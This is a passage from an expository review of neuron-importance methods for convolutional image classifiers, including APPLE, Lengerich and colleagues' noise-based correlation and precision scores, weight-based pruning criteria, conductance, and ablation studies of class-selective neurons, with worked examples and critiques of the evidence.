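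It is less clear why the four scores did better than a random draw of neurons. Konam and colleagues took the similar results as a sign that all four scores work. But the weight scores pick mostly the same neurons for every photograph, and those neurons' patches land on the object as often as the patches of neurons picked for their activity on that photograph. Perhaps most active neurons have patches that touch the object, because the object is usually large and full of detail. The random draw may then have done worse because it included neurons that were inactive on the image, for which a deconvnet returns a blank picture. The paper does not state whether the draw skipped such neurons. A comparison with random neurons of similar activity would have settled this.

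A patch that touches the object is weak evidence that the network used the object, as the pavement example showed. Konam's thesis nevertheless concluded that the person classifier had predicted "person" for the right reasons, because the boxes around its patches were centred on people.

Konam and colleagues also compared APPLE's boxes with class activation mapping, a heatmap method that requires changes to the network. Together, the boxes covered the entire object and always more of it than the heatmap did, which the researchers considered an advantage. But if a network recognises a bear by its nose, an accurate map should cover little more than the nose.

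The labels barely distinguish the chosen neurons from random ones. Ranking by weight sum did slightly worse than random selection, and ranking by activation sum did best, at 8 percentage points above random. That lead is probably not due to chance, but it shows only that the patches were easier to name, because a label counts as correct if it describes the patch, whether or not the neuron matters to the network.

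Konam and colleagues found the good result for random neurons unsurprising, because "none" was one of the labels and was the right answer for the nearly half of random patches that missed the object. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the thesis, where the patch classifier was right on fewer than 10% of the background patches. At that rate, it could have labelled at most about 59% of the random patches correctly (all of the 54% that touched the object, plus a tenth of the other 46%), but it scored 61.4%. Either the patch classifier had become much better at recognising background, or something else explains the result. Scoring only the patches that touched the object would have made the comparison fairer.

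The paper proposes a better test as future work, which is to block out the important patches and check whether a neuron's importance correlates with the change in the class score. This would extend Zeiler and Fergus's grey square from a few examples to a measurement. It would also compare APPLE's rankings with the network's output, which neither published test did. It would still test only image regions, and testing the neurons themselves would require ablation.

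### Do large weights mark important neurons?

Two of APPLE's scores assume that neurons with large outgoing weights matter more. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this assumption in 2026, but they studied single weights rather than channels, so their results bear on APPLE only indirectly. They ranked every weight in a network by its size, and again by how much accuracy fell when they set that weight alone to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings shared at most about 25% of their weights, except in a small network trained on charts of futures prices, where they shared 42%. Two unrelated rankings would share 10%.

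These overlaps may understate the true connection. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that in a large network, setting one weight to zero changes the accuracy so little that the effect is hard to tell from noise. The ranking by accuracy is therefore partly random, which reduces its overlap with any other ranking.

The largest weights matter as a group. When Chen and colleagues added the same small amount to every weight in the top tenth of a ResNet-18, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) fell by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth. They also set a tenth of the weights to zero and retrained the rest of the network, which regained its accuracy unless the tenth removed was the largest. Most of the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1% of weights. Weight size therefore helps identify which large groups of weights a network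 depends on, but is much less useful for identifying which individual weights matter.

For whole channels, the best evidence comes from pruning, which removes filters to make a network smaller and faster. Many pruning methods remove the filters with the smallest weights first. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, tested this rule on a VGG-16 that they had retrained to recognise 200 species of bird. They removed each of its 4,224 neurons in turn and recorded how much the network's error changed. They then compared the neurons' ranking by this change with their ranking by weight size, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

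In layers 5, 6 and 7, which APPLE uses, the correlations for weight size were 0.28, 0.18 and 0.19, while those for average activation were higher, at 0.41 to 0.54. This result came out about half a year before Konam's thesis. It does not hold for every network, since the correlation for weight size was 0.57 in AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

*Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison on three newer networks trained on ImageNet and found a stronger relationship between weight size and importance, with average correlations within layers of 0.60 to 0.74. An estimate based on gradients reached 0.85 to 0.97, and Molchanov and colleagues concluded that weight size is not a good representation of importance. That is fair if a better measure is available, but picking neurons by a measure with a correlation of 0.7 is still much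 better than picking them at random.

Researchers still use weight size to prune networks. *Loss-Aware Automatic Selection of Structured Pruning Criteria for Deep Neural Network Acceleration* (2025) has an algorithm choose from several criteria, including weight size, because no rule for ranking filters is widely accepted. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, compared pruning scores on three networks trained on small photographs in 100 classes. On VGG-16, weight size preserved accuracy best, 9.7 percentage points ahead of the best score based on how much of its input a channel captures and how much it overlaps with other channels. On ResNet-18, weight size trailed the best such score by at least 32 points.

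The success of pruning only partly supports APPLE. Pruning works if the neurons with the smallest weights are dispensable, whereas APPLE relies on the neurons with the largest weights being the most important. A ranking by weight could be reliable at the bottom and nearly random at the top.

A neuron with large weights can also be dispensable if other neurons carry the same signal, and its own weights don't show whether they do. Safaai and colleagues removed single channels and then replaced each one with a reconstruction from eight others in its layer. When removing a channel did noticeable damage, the reconstruction typically undid about two thirds of it.

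Neither of the Molchanov studies tested APPLE's weight scores. Both measured the size of a neuron's incoming weights, ignoring their signs, while APPLE uses the sum or variance of the outgoing ones. The sum seems unlikely to do better, since positive and negative weights can cancel. The size of outgoing weights is also partly arbitrary, because halving them and doubling the neuron's activations leaves the network's output unchanged.

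## Ranking neurons by their behaviour under noise (2017)

APPLE's scores use at most one photograph and ignore the network's output. Lengerich and colleagues worried that scores taken from one input could be sensitive to noise. They kept APPLE's procedure but ranked the neurons in two new ways, both using many slightly altered copies of the photograph. *Activation-output correlation*, which they read as a measure of influence, ranks highest the neurons whose activation rises and falls with the network's output. *Activation precision* ranks highest the neurons whose activation barely changes. They took this stability as a sign that a neuron detects generalisable features, which would also help with photographs the network has not seen.

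The altered copies come from LIME, a 2016 method that explains a single prediction of any classifier by changing the input many times and fitting a simple linear model to the results. LIME's explanations are in terms of the input, but Lengerich and colleagues wanted one in terms of neurons because they hoped it would help engineers debug and improve the network.

### Fifty copies of one photograph

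The method has four steps:

1. Multiply every pixel value by its own random number, drawn from a bell curve centred on 1 and written 1 + N(0, 0.1). Repeat this 50 times to get 50 noisy copies.
2. Run the copies through the network and record the activations and the output for each.
3. In each of layers 3 to 9, score every neuron by correlation or by precision and keep the top five, which gives 35 neurons per photograph for each score.
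4. Trace each of these neurons back to a patch of the photograph with a deconvnet.

The notation does not specify whether 0.1 is the standard deviation or the variance of the noise. A typical pixel changes by about 10% in the first case and about 32% in the second. Because the noise multiplies the pixel values, bright pixels change more than dark ones, and pure black pixels do not change.

Write $a_k^{(t)}$ for the activation of neuron $k$ on copy $t$, $o_t$ for the network's output on that copy, and a bar for the average over all $n$ copies. The first score is the size of the ordinary correlation coefficient:

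$$\text{correlation}_k=\left|\frac{\sum_{t}(a_k^{(t)}-\bar a_k)(o_t-\bar o)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t}(a_k^{(t)}-\bar a_k)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{t}(o_t-\bar o)^2}}\right|$$

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a neuron that pushes the output down counts as much as one that pushes it up. The formula takes one number per neuron and copy, but a neuron's activation is a map. Lengerich and colleagues do not specify how to reduce the map to a number, though summing its values is the obvious choice.

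The second score works position by position. For each of the $R\times C$ positions in a neuron's map, take the variance of the activation over the copies, then average the reciprocals:

$$\text{precision}_k=\frac{1}{RC}\sum_{i,j}\frac{1}{\operatorname{Var}_t\,a_k^{(t)}(i,j)}$$

Precision is an average of reciprocal variances, so it depends mostly on the positions where the neuron is steadiest. A neuron with variances of 0.01 and 1 at two positions has a precision of 50.5, while one with a variance of 0.5 at both has a precision of 2, although their average variances are almost the same.

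A neuron that is off in every copy has no variance, so its precision would be infinite. Lengerich and colleagues first discard neurons whose activation is below a threshold $\lambda$, but they do not give its value. Some of the remaining neurons are active in one part of the photograph and off in another, and a single position that is zero in every copy makes the whole average infinite. Their notation refers to the signal before the ReLU, where exact zeros are rare, and this may be how they avoided the problem.

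The precision formula printed in their paper differs from the one above. It replaces the variance with $\sum_t a^2-(\sum_t a)^2$, which omits the factors of $1/n$. For an activation with mean $m$ and variance $v$, that expression equals $nv-n(n-1)m^2$. With 50 copies, it is negative unless the variance is more than 49 times the squared mean. A constant activation should get the highest precision but gets a negative one, and a ranking by the printed formula would come close to a ranking by average activation. This is probably only a printing error, since the text describes the score as a penalty on variance and "precision" is the statistical term for the reciprocal of a variance. Their printed versions of APPLE's variance scores omit the same factors.

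### Three neurons and one score

A small example shows how the two scores can disagree with ablation. Suppose a layer has three neurons, each with a single activation, and the class score is A + 0·B + 2·C. Neuron B responds to the same thing as A, half as strongly, and the score ignores it. Neuron C is unaffected by the noise. Over five copies:

| | Activation on the five copies | Correlation with the score | Precision | Fall in the mean score on ablation |
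| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9, 8, 8.5, 9.5, 7.5 | 1 | 2 | 8.5 |
| B | 4.5, 4, 4.25, 4.75, 3.75 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | undefined | infinite | 10 |

The score on the five copies is 19, 18, 18.5, 19.5 and 17.5, so it rises and falls with both A and B. Correlation therefore does not distinguish A, which produces the changes in the score, from B, which has no effect on it. C is constant, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. If C varied very slightly and independently of A, its correlation would be close to 0 and it would rank last, although it contributes more than half of the score.

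Precision ranks C correctly, at least when judged by ablation. But it scores B four times as high as A only because B's values are half as large. The formula as printed would give A about −0.0007, C −0.002 and B about −0.0028, which is the order of their average activations.

### Correlation also measures shared input

When the noise is small, we can work out what the correlation measures in a real network. Close to the original photograph, activations and output change almost in proportion to the noise. Let $x_p$ be the value of pixel $p$ and define

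$$g_k(p)=x_p\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial x_p},\qquad h(p)=x_p\,\frac{\partial o}{\partial x_p}$$

These are the gradient maps of the neuron and of the output, with each pixel weighted by its brightness because the noise is proportional to brightness. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and there are enough copies, then

$$\text{correlation}_k\approx\frac{|g_k\cdot h|}{\lVert g_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert},\qquad \operatorname{Var}_t\,a_k\approx\sigma^2\lVert g_k\rVert^2$$

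The correlation is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two maps. It is high when the neuron and the output are sensitive to the same pixels in the same proportions, whether or not the output depends on the neuron.

The neuron's own influence is one part of this. Suppose the output is locally a weighted sum of the activations in the neuron's layer, where $w_m$ is the change in output per unit of activation of neuron $m$. The covariance in the top half of the correlation formula then splits into two parts:

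$$\operatorname{Cov}(a_k,o)=w_k\operatorname{Var}(a_k)+\sum_{m\neq k}w_m\operatorname{Cov}(a_k,a_m)$$

The first term is neuron $k$'s influence multiplied by the size of its fluctuations. The sum after it adds the influence of every other neuron that fluctuates along with $k$. In layer 5 of VGG-16, that sum has 255 terms. It would be zero if the neurons fluctuated independently, but all the filters in a layer take the same channels as input, so noise in one pixel affects many of them at once. In the example, B's correlation comes entirely from this sum.

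Neuroscientists have studied the same problem in the brain. If a monkey sees the same faint stimulus many times, its decision varies from trial to trial, and so does the activity of its sensory neurons. These repeated trials correspond to the noisy copies. Choice probability measures how well one neuron's fluctuations predict the decision. Haefner and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, derived how choice probabilities depend on both each neuron's weight in the decision and the fluctuations that the neurons share. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, use a closely related measure called choice correlation. For a linear network, their formula is the covariance above divided by the two standard deviations, so apart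 from the sign, it is the quantity that Lengerich and colleagues measured.

*Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements* (Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis, 2014) extended the example of neuron B to a simulation of 1,000 neurons, only half of which contributed to the decision. The other 500 had a weight of zero but still predicted the decision better than chance when they shared noise with the first half. When Gu and colleagues removed this shared noise, the 500 neurons stopped predicting the decision, and their choice probabilities grew only as they received more weight.

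Correlation can still be a useful guide to influence. Gu and colleagues compared two models with recordings from monkeys judging which way they were moving. A model in which the brain gives neurons different weights fitted the recordings and the monkeys' behaviour substantially better than one based on shared noise alone.

But ranking whole brain areas by correlation can also give the wrong order. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues describe the same kind of task, in which neurons in area VIP predicted monkeys' choices much better than neurons in area MSTd. Yet switching off MSTd impaired the monkeys' performance, and switching off VIP did not. The comparison with a trained classifier is imperfect because a brain may compensate for losing one area by relying more on others, which a classifier with fixed weights cannot do.

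More recently, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, recorded electrical signals from two visual areas in monkeys before and after silencing the neurons there with a drug. Signal power between 30 and 70 hertz predicted the monkeys' decisions about as well after the silencing as before (a choice probability of 0.521, against 0.526 before and 0.5 for chance). These effects are small, but local neurons that fire no spikes cannot pass the signal on, so this part of the correlation with decisions must have had another cause. At higher frequencies, the correlation disappeared when the neurons were silenced.

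VGG-16, unlike a brain, has no feedback from the decision to earlier layers, so a neuron can correlate with the output only by influencing it or by sharing input with neurons that do. Lengerich and colleagues add noise to the pixels, which makes the neurons vary together. An analyst could instead add independent noise to each neuron's activation, which would remove the correlations between neurons. In the three-neuron example, 10% noise of this kind around the average activations gives correlations with the output of 0.65 for A, 0 for B and 0.76 for C. These correlations rank the neurons in the same order as ablation and are proportional to the ablation effects, because in a linear network both depend on the neuron's weight times its activation. Measuring them well in a layer of 512 neurons would take many more than 50 copies, because each neuron accounts for only a small part of the output's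 variation.

In *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, Lindsay and Miller (2018) compared how well neurons in VGG-16 track a class with how they influence its score, using 20 kinds of object. For each neuron, they computed how much more strongly it responded to photographs of one kind than to the rest, and whether raising its activity would make the network more likely to choose that kind. Averaged across the 20 kinds, the correlation between the two measures rose from about 0.2 in the first layers to 0.5 in the last. Even in the last four convolutional layers, raising the activity of some neurons that strongly preferred an object made the network less likely to recognise it.

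They then amplified or damped each neuron in one layer and tested whether the network got better at finding a given object in photographs that contained several objects. In layers 5 to 8, adjusting neurons by their computed effect on the classification worked better than adjusting them by their preference. The study used differences between photographs rather than noise added to one photograph, so it does not directly test the 2017 score. But it shows that, in these layers, the neurons whose activity closely tracks a class are often not the ones that most affect the classification.

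### Why a neuron stays steady

Precision, like APPLE's scores, has nothing to do with the output. Using it to explain a decision assumes that steady neurons detect generalisable features. Lengerich and colleagues argue that small noise leaves the true label unchanged, so a perfect model would give the same output for every noisy copy, and they extend this reasoning to individual neurons. However, a neuron can be steady for at least three reasons that have little to do with generalisation.

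A neuron with high precision may just have small activations. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes a symmetry of ReLU networks. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. This also holds with max pooling, because the largest value in a block is still the largest after scaling. If we divide neuron A's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiply its outgoing weight by ten, its precision rises from 2 to 200, but the score, the effect of ablation and the correlation stay the same.

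In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) tested how rescaling neurons affects a ranking by variance, which is essentially the precision ranking in reverse. Rescaling by factors between 0.01 and 100 produced networks that computed identical functions, but the sets of neurons the ranking selected in them overlapped by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random selection would give about 0.33. A score that multiplied variance by the squared size of the outgoing weights selected the same neurons every time.

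Training gives each neuron a particular scale, so a precision ranking of a given network is repeatable, but it is still biased towards small activations. If a neuron's fluctuations are proportional to its activation, halving the activation quadruples its precision, so the top-ranked neurons will tend to be those just above the threshold $\lambda$. Dividing a neuron's mean activation by its standard deviation would remove the dependence on scale, and A and B would both score 12.

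Averaging also makes a neuron's output steadier. If a neuron averages $N$ pixels of brightness $x$, their independent noise partly cancels, and the variance of its output is $\sigma^2x^2/N$. A neuron that averages 100 pixels therefore has 100 times the precision of one that copies a single pixel of the same brightness, regardless of what either neuron detects.

This ranking favours large smooth areas over edges, even when the neurons receive the same pixels. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values of 100 and 60, with noise of 10%. Their average is 80, with a variance of 34. Their difference, which a simple edge detector computes, is 40, with a variance of 136. The average therefore has four times the precision. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation still favours the average, which scores 13.7 against 3.4 for the difference. A neuron that adds up the light from a wide stretch of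 paving could thus rank above one that responds to the outline of a head.

Finally, a neuron may be steady because its activation is the same for every photograph. If neuron C's activation were always 5, it would add a constant to the score. Setting it to zero would lower the score by 10, but C would not help explain why this photograph, and not another, got the label "person".

*Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025), by contrast, treats steadiness as a reason to remove a neuron. It ranks neurons by the variance of their activation over a data set and replaces each of the lowest-variance neurons with its average activation. The expected squared error from this replacement equals the neuron's variance, so replacing a neuron that never varies causes no error. The two methods do not contradict each other, because pruning uses variance between photographs,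 while precision uses variance between noisy copies of one photograph. A useful detector should vary a lot between photographs and little between copies. Because precision does not measure variation between photographs, it cannot distinguish a good detector from a neuron with constant output.

There is some evidence that stability under noise is associated with good features, although none of it concerns precision itself. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018) builds on the observation that noise added at one layer of a trained network tends to have little effect on the higher layers. Networks with this property can do with fewer parameters, which gives better mathematical guarantees about how they will perform on new data. The paper measures how much a layer's weight matrix $M$ amplifies noise relative to the signal $x$, using the ratio $\lVert M\rVert_F^2\lVert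 x\rVert^2/\lVert Mx\rVert^2$ (where $\lVert M\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights). Doubling all the weights leaves this ratio unchanged, so it avoids the problem of scale. But the ratio describes a whole layer, so it does not identify which neurons matter.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) suggests from a sensitivity analysis that, for individual neurons, interpretable features may be more robust to changes in the input. This partly supports the reading of Lengerich and colleagues. But a network may not use the features that people find easy to interpret, and it may rely on fragile features that predict its labels well.

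### What fifty copies can establish

Correlations from a small sample can be large by chance, and picking the top few out of hundreds favours these chance correlations. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the distribution of the squared correlation between independent, normally distributed variables. With $n$ samples, it is a Beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(n-2)/2$. With 50 copies, the parameters are 1/2 and 24, and a single unrelated neuron would typically show a correlation of about 0.1.

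The largest of many such correlations is much higher. If the neurons were independent of each other and unrelated to the output, it would average about 0.40 in layers 3 and 4 (128 neurons), 0.42 in layers 5 to 7 (256 neurons) and 0.45 in layers 8 and 9 (512 neurons). The fifth-largest of the 512 would still be around 0.37, so noise alone can produce a full list of "important" neurons. Fan, Han and Liu (2013) demonstrated the effect in *Challenges of Big Data analysis* with 60 samples of up to 6,400 unrelated variables. The largest accidental correlation rose as they included more variables.

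*Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) proposes comparing the top correlation with the distribution of the largest correlation that arises by chance, and distrusting it if it falls below that distribution's 90th or 95th percentile. For 512 independent neurons and 50 copies, the 95th percentile is about 0.52. Lengerich and colleagues do not report the sizes of their correlations, so it is unclear how many of the selected neurons would pass this test.

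Chance correlations may be less of a problem in practice, because neurons in one layer are not independent and many of them probably do share input with the output. Even then, 50 copies are too few to rank neurons with similar correlations. An estimate of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.05, so two such neurons could easily swap places. Using more copies would help, and each one requires only one more forward pass. With 1,000 copies, the largest chance correlation among 512 neurons would fall to about 0.1.

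The small sample affects precision less. A variance estimated from 50 copies has a standard error of about 20%, which hardly matters if the neurons' variances differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

### The tests on photographs of people

Lengerich and colleagues tested both rankings on a VGG-16 that they had trained on the INRIA photographs to tell pictures with people from pictures without. They compared their two scores with APPLE's four in two ways. *Localisation* is the share of patches that contain any pixels of a person, which they judged by eye. *Accuracy* is how well a separate, smaller convolutional network learned to classify the patches. The results are averages over five test photographs:

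| Ranking | Localisation, top 5 | Localisation, top 20 | Accuracy, top 5 | Accuracy, top 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation precision | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.940 | 0.901 |
| Activation-output correlation | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.705 | 0.931 |
| Weight sum | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.607 | 0.703 |
| Weight variance | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.787 | 0.948 |
| Activation sum | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.734 | 0.862 |
| Activation variance | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.711 | 0.857 |

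The precision ranking localises best, but its lead is tiny with the top five neurons. Each ranking has 175 patches, 35 from each of five photographs, so the gap between 0.96 and 0.94 is only three or four patches. The lead is more convincing with the top 20 neurons, at 0.91 against 0.85 for correlation and about 0.80 for the rest. But all the patches come from the same five photographs, so one unusual picture could account for much of the difference.

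The table does not include neurons picked at random for comparison. In the later test of APPLE on 360 photographs, 54% of random patches touched the object, which suggests that all six rankings do better than chance here too. Any ranking that favours neurons with large patches will also do well on this measure, and Lengerich and colleagues observe that the patches from layers 8 and 9 cover large parts of the photograph.

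With the top five neurons, ranking by precision gives the highest accuracy, 0.94, well ahead of 0.787 for weight variance. With the top 20, its accuracy falls to 0.901, below weight variance at 0.948 and correlation at 0.931. The additional patches raised the accuracy of every other ranking by 10 to 23 percentage points.

The success of weight variance casts doubt on accuracy as a measure of what the network used. That ranking selects mostly the same neurons in every photograph, and their patches may have been easy for the smaller network to classify because they were so uniform. The smaller network could also have learned from anything that distinguishes photographs with people from those without, including the street in the background.

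Lengerich and colleagues repeated the accuracy test throughout the training of VGG-16. After each epoch (one pass through the training photographs), they selected the top five patches for each photograph, trained the smaller network on them, and tested it on held-out data. Patches selected by precision gave higher accuracy than those selected by correlation at every stage. Early in VGG-16's training, they also gave higher accuracy than VGG-16 achieved on the whole photographs, but by the end VGG-16 was more accurate.

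They concluded that precision can find neurons that detect generalisable features before the full network has learned to use them. They may be right, but the small network's early lead has a simpler explanation. Small networks usually learn faster than large ones, and this one was trained separately on the patches when VGG-16 had barely begun training. It needed only patches that showed recognisable parts of people. And if VGG-16 was still classifying poorly at that stage, patches that supported a better classification cannot have explained its decisions well.

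The last experiment compared the rankings by correlation and by precision, using the Jaccard index to measure how much the neurons they selected overlapped. The index is the number of neurons that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap grew during training, roughly in line with VGG-16's accuracy.

The growing overlap between the two rankings is curious because the scores seem to conflict. Correlation can be calculated only if the output varies between copies, so it would be undefined for every neuron in the perfect model that Lengerich and colleagues describe, which gives the same output for every copy. One possible reason for the overlap is that a trained network's output is a stable combination of many pixels, and neurons that average over the same pixels would be both steady and correlated with it. Another is that fewer neurons respond to any given photograph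 as training goes on, which would leave both rankings with fewer candidates. Two random sets of five neurons usually have none in common if they are drawn from 256, but share two or three if they are drawn from ten.

Lengerich and colleagues took the convergence as a sign that correlation finds neurons with a large influence on the output and precision finds neurons with generalisable features. However, two rankings can agree even if neither measures the property attributed to it, and they did not change a neuron's activation in any of the experiments to see whether the output also changed.

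## Measuring influence by gradients, removal and Shapley values (2018–2026)

Lengerich and colleagues ranked neurons by influence without changing any of them. From 2018 onwards, other researchers changed neurons, usually by removing them, or used gradients to estimate what a change would do. Their measures often disagree because a neuron's effect on the output depends on the size of the change, which other neurons keep working, and what value replaces the old one.

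### Average gradients

The derivative of the output with respect to a neuron is a cheap measure of influence, since one backward pass gives it for every neuron at once. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, extended it from one photograph to many. They cut the network in two at a chosen layer. The lower part, $h$, turns an image $x$ into the layer's activations $z$, and the upper part, $g$, turns those into the quantity the analyst wants to explain. The *distributional influence* of activation $j$ is

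$$\chi_j=\int \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right|_{h(x)}P(x)\,dx$$

where $P$ describes the images of interest. If $P$ is a single photograph, this is the ordinary gradient. If $P$ covers all photographs of chainsaws, it is the average gradient over them.

The quantity can also be the difference between two class scores, which helps explain why a network favours one class over the other. APPLE's scores could not address that question. Leino and colleagues subtracted the "convertible" score from the "sports car" score and looked for the neuron in layer 8 of VGG-16 that most influenced the difference. In most photographs, the pixels that drove this neuron were on the car's roof.

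To test the measure, they used VGG-16's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 units holding one number each. They kept the units with the most positive and most negative influence on a class, set the rest of the layer to zero, and counted how many photographs of the class the reduced network recognised. The full network recognised 14% of the chainsaws, while the reduced network recognised 71% when units were ranked by influence and 21% when they were ranked by average activation. Over five randomly chosen classes, the averages were 46% for the full network, 81% with influence ranking and 57% with activation ranking. Recognition can improve because removing units that support other classes reduces the competition with the chosen class.

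This is good evidence that activation is a poor guide to influence, at least in that layer. The top 1% or so of units by influence was sometimes enough to match the full network, while ranking by activation required at least half of them. The test shows less about how the full network recognises chainsaws, because Leino and colleagues tried sets of many sizes and reported the best, and a network that recognises five times as many chainsaws as the original no longer makes the same decisions. They also report a precision of exactly 1.0 throughout, so none of the networks ever labelled another object "chainsaw". That is surprising with a thousand classes, and perhaps the test included few photographs of other things.

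Like activation precision, the gradient depends on the arbitrary scale of a neuron's weights. Multiplying the gradient by the activation removes this dependence. The product is also zero for an inactive neuron, as it should be, because setting that neuron to zero changes nothing.

### Conductance

A gradient measures only the effect of a very small change, so it can miss a neuron whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a neuron computes $y=2x$, the output is $\min(y,1)$, and the input is $x=1$. Then $y$ is 2 and the output is 1, which comes entirely from this neuron. But the output stops rising at $y=1$, so the gradient is zero.

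Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, use this example to motivate *conductance* (they print max where their numbers require min). Conductance adds up gradients while the photograph fades in from a baseline image $x'$, usually black. For a neuron $y$ and an output $F$,

$$\text{Cond}^{y}(x)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

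where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full photograph. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that this is equivalent to a simpler formula. By the chain rule, the sum over pixels is just the rate at which $y$ changes during the fade, so

$$\text{Cond}^{y}(x)=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

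At each step of the fade, we multiply the change in the neuron by the output's current sensitivity to it, and add up the products. In the example, $y$ rises from 0 to 2. The first half of the rise contributes 1 and the second half contributes nothing, so the conductance is 1, which is the whole output. In general, the conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the outputs for the photograph and the baseline.

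Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with ablation in an Inception network, using 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph they took the ten top-ranked filters, removed them one at a time, and recorded how far the class score fell. The drop correlated at 0.79 with conductance, 0.49 with the average gradient along the fade (a version of distributional influence) and only 0.07 with activation. Removing filters in order of conductance changed the network's answer after 3.7 filters on average, while removing the top ten by average gradient changed it for only 5 of the 100 photographs.

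Gradient times activation did even better, with a correlation of 0.92. Dhamdhere and colleagues discount this because removing one filter at a time is almost the same calculation as a gradient. The objection is fair if the aim is to describe a filter's part in the whole computation, but gradient times activation was still better at predicting the effect of single removals. Conductance did better when they trained small classifiers on a few selected filters. With five filters, the classifiers were 69% accurate using conductance and 57% using gradient times activation, although the gap shrank to 3 points with 20 filters.

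During the fade, every neuron in the layer changes at once, and conductance divides the resulting change in the output among them. It therefore does not measure the effect of changing one neuron alone.

### The dispute over class-selective neurons

It is tempting to explain a network through the neurons that respond to one class, such as "cat neurons", and to assume that the network relies on them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption by ablation. They measured each neuron's class selectivity as

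$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average for all the other classes. They then set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's error on test images grew.

Morcos and Barrett (2018) concluded in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* that neurons selective for cats are no more important than neurons with no obvious preference. The rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was 0.095 in a small network trained on handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, mostly because of the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective neurons did no more harm than removing others.

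*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment but examined each class separately. One neuron in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a more selective neuron did more damage to its worst-affected class but less to overall accuracy, so both groups' findings hold.

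Picking the worst of 365 classes after the fact exaggerates the damage, because each class had only 200 test photographs. But a loss of 23 points is 46 photographs, and the damaged classes are the ones where beds matter, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the result. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing neurons with large incoming weights did more damage by both measures, which gives some support to ranking neurons by weight size.

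Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, attribute part of the disagreement to comparing neurons across layers. They removed increasingly large groups of neurons from small fully connected networks. Across the whole network, a neuron's selectivity did not predict the damage from removing it, but within a layer of ReLU neurons, removing the more selective ones did more damage. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears when the groups are merged. Neurons in deeper layers are more selective, but Morcos and colleagues had found that removing neurons from early layers does more damage. The paradox cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Morcos and colleagues found no such trend within the later layers of their convolutional networks.

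Another objection, from *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), is that ablating a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how to test this by penalising selectivity during training and seeing how the network turns out. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters for learning in the first few epochs. Ablation can still be used to explain a decision, because the explanation concerns the finished network.

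Bau and colleagues named neurons and also tested the effect of removing them. To name a neuron, they took the image regions where its activation was in its top 1%, compared them with the regions that a separate program had marked for 1,825 visual concepts, and chose the best match. They ranked neurons by how much damage their removal did on training photographs, then measured the effect on new photographs, which avoids picking the worst-affected class after the fact.

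In the ski-resort test described earlier, removing the four neurons whose loss did the most damage lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Keeping only the top 20 of the layer's 512 neurons left it at 77.7%. On average across all 365 classes, removing a class's top 20 neurons reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, close to guessing, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. A small group of neurons is thus necessary and nearly sufficient for separating one kind of scene from the rest.

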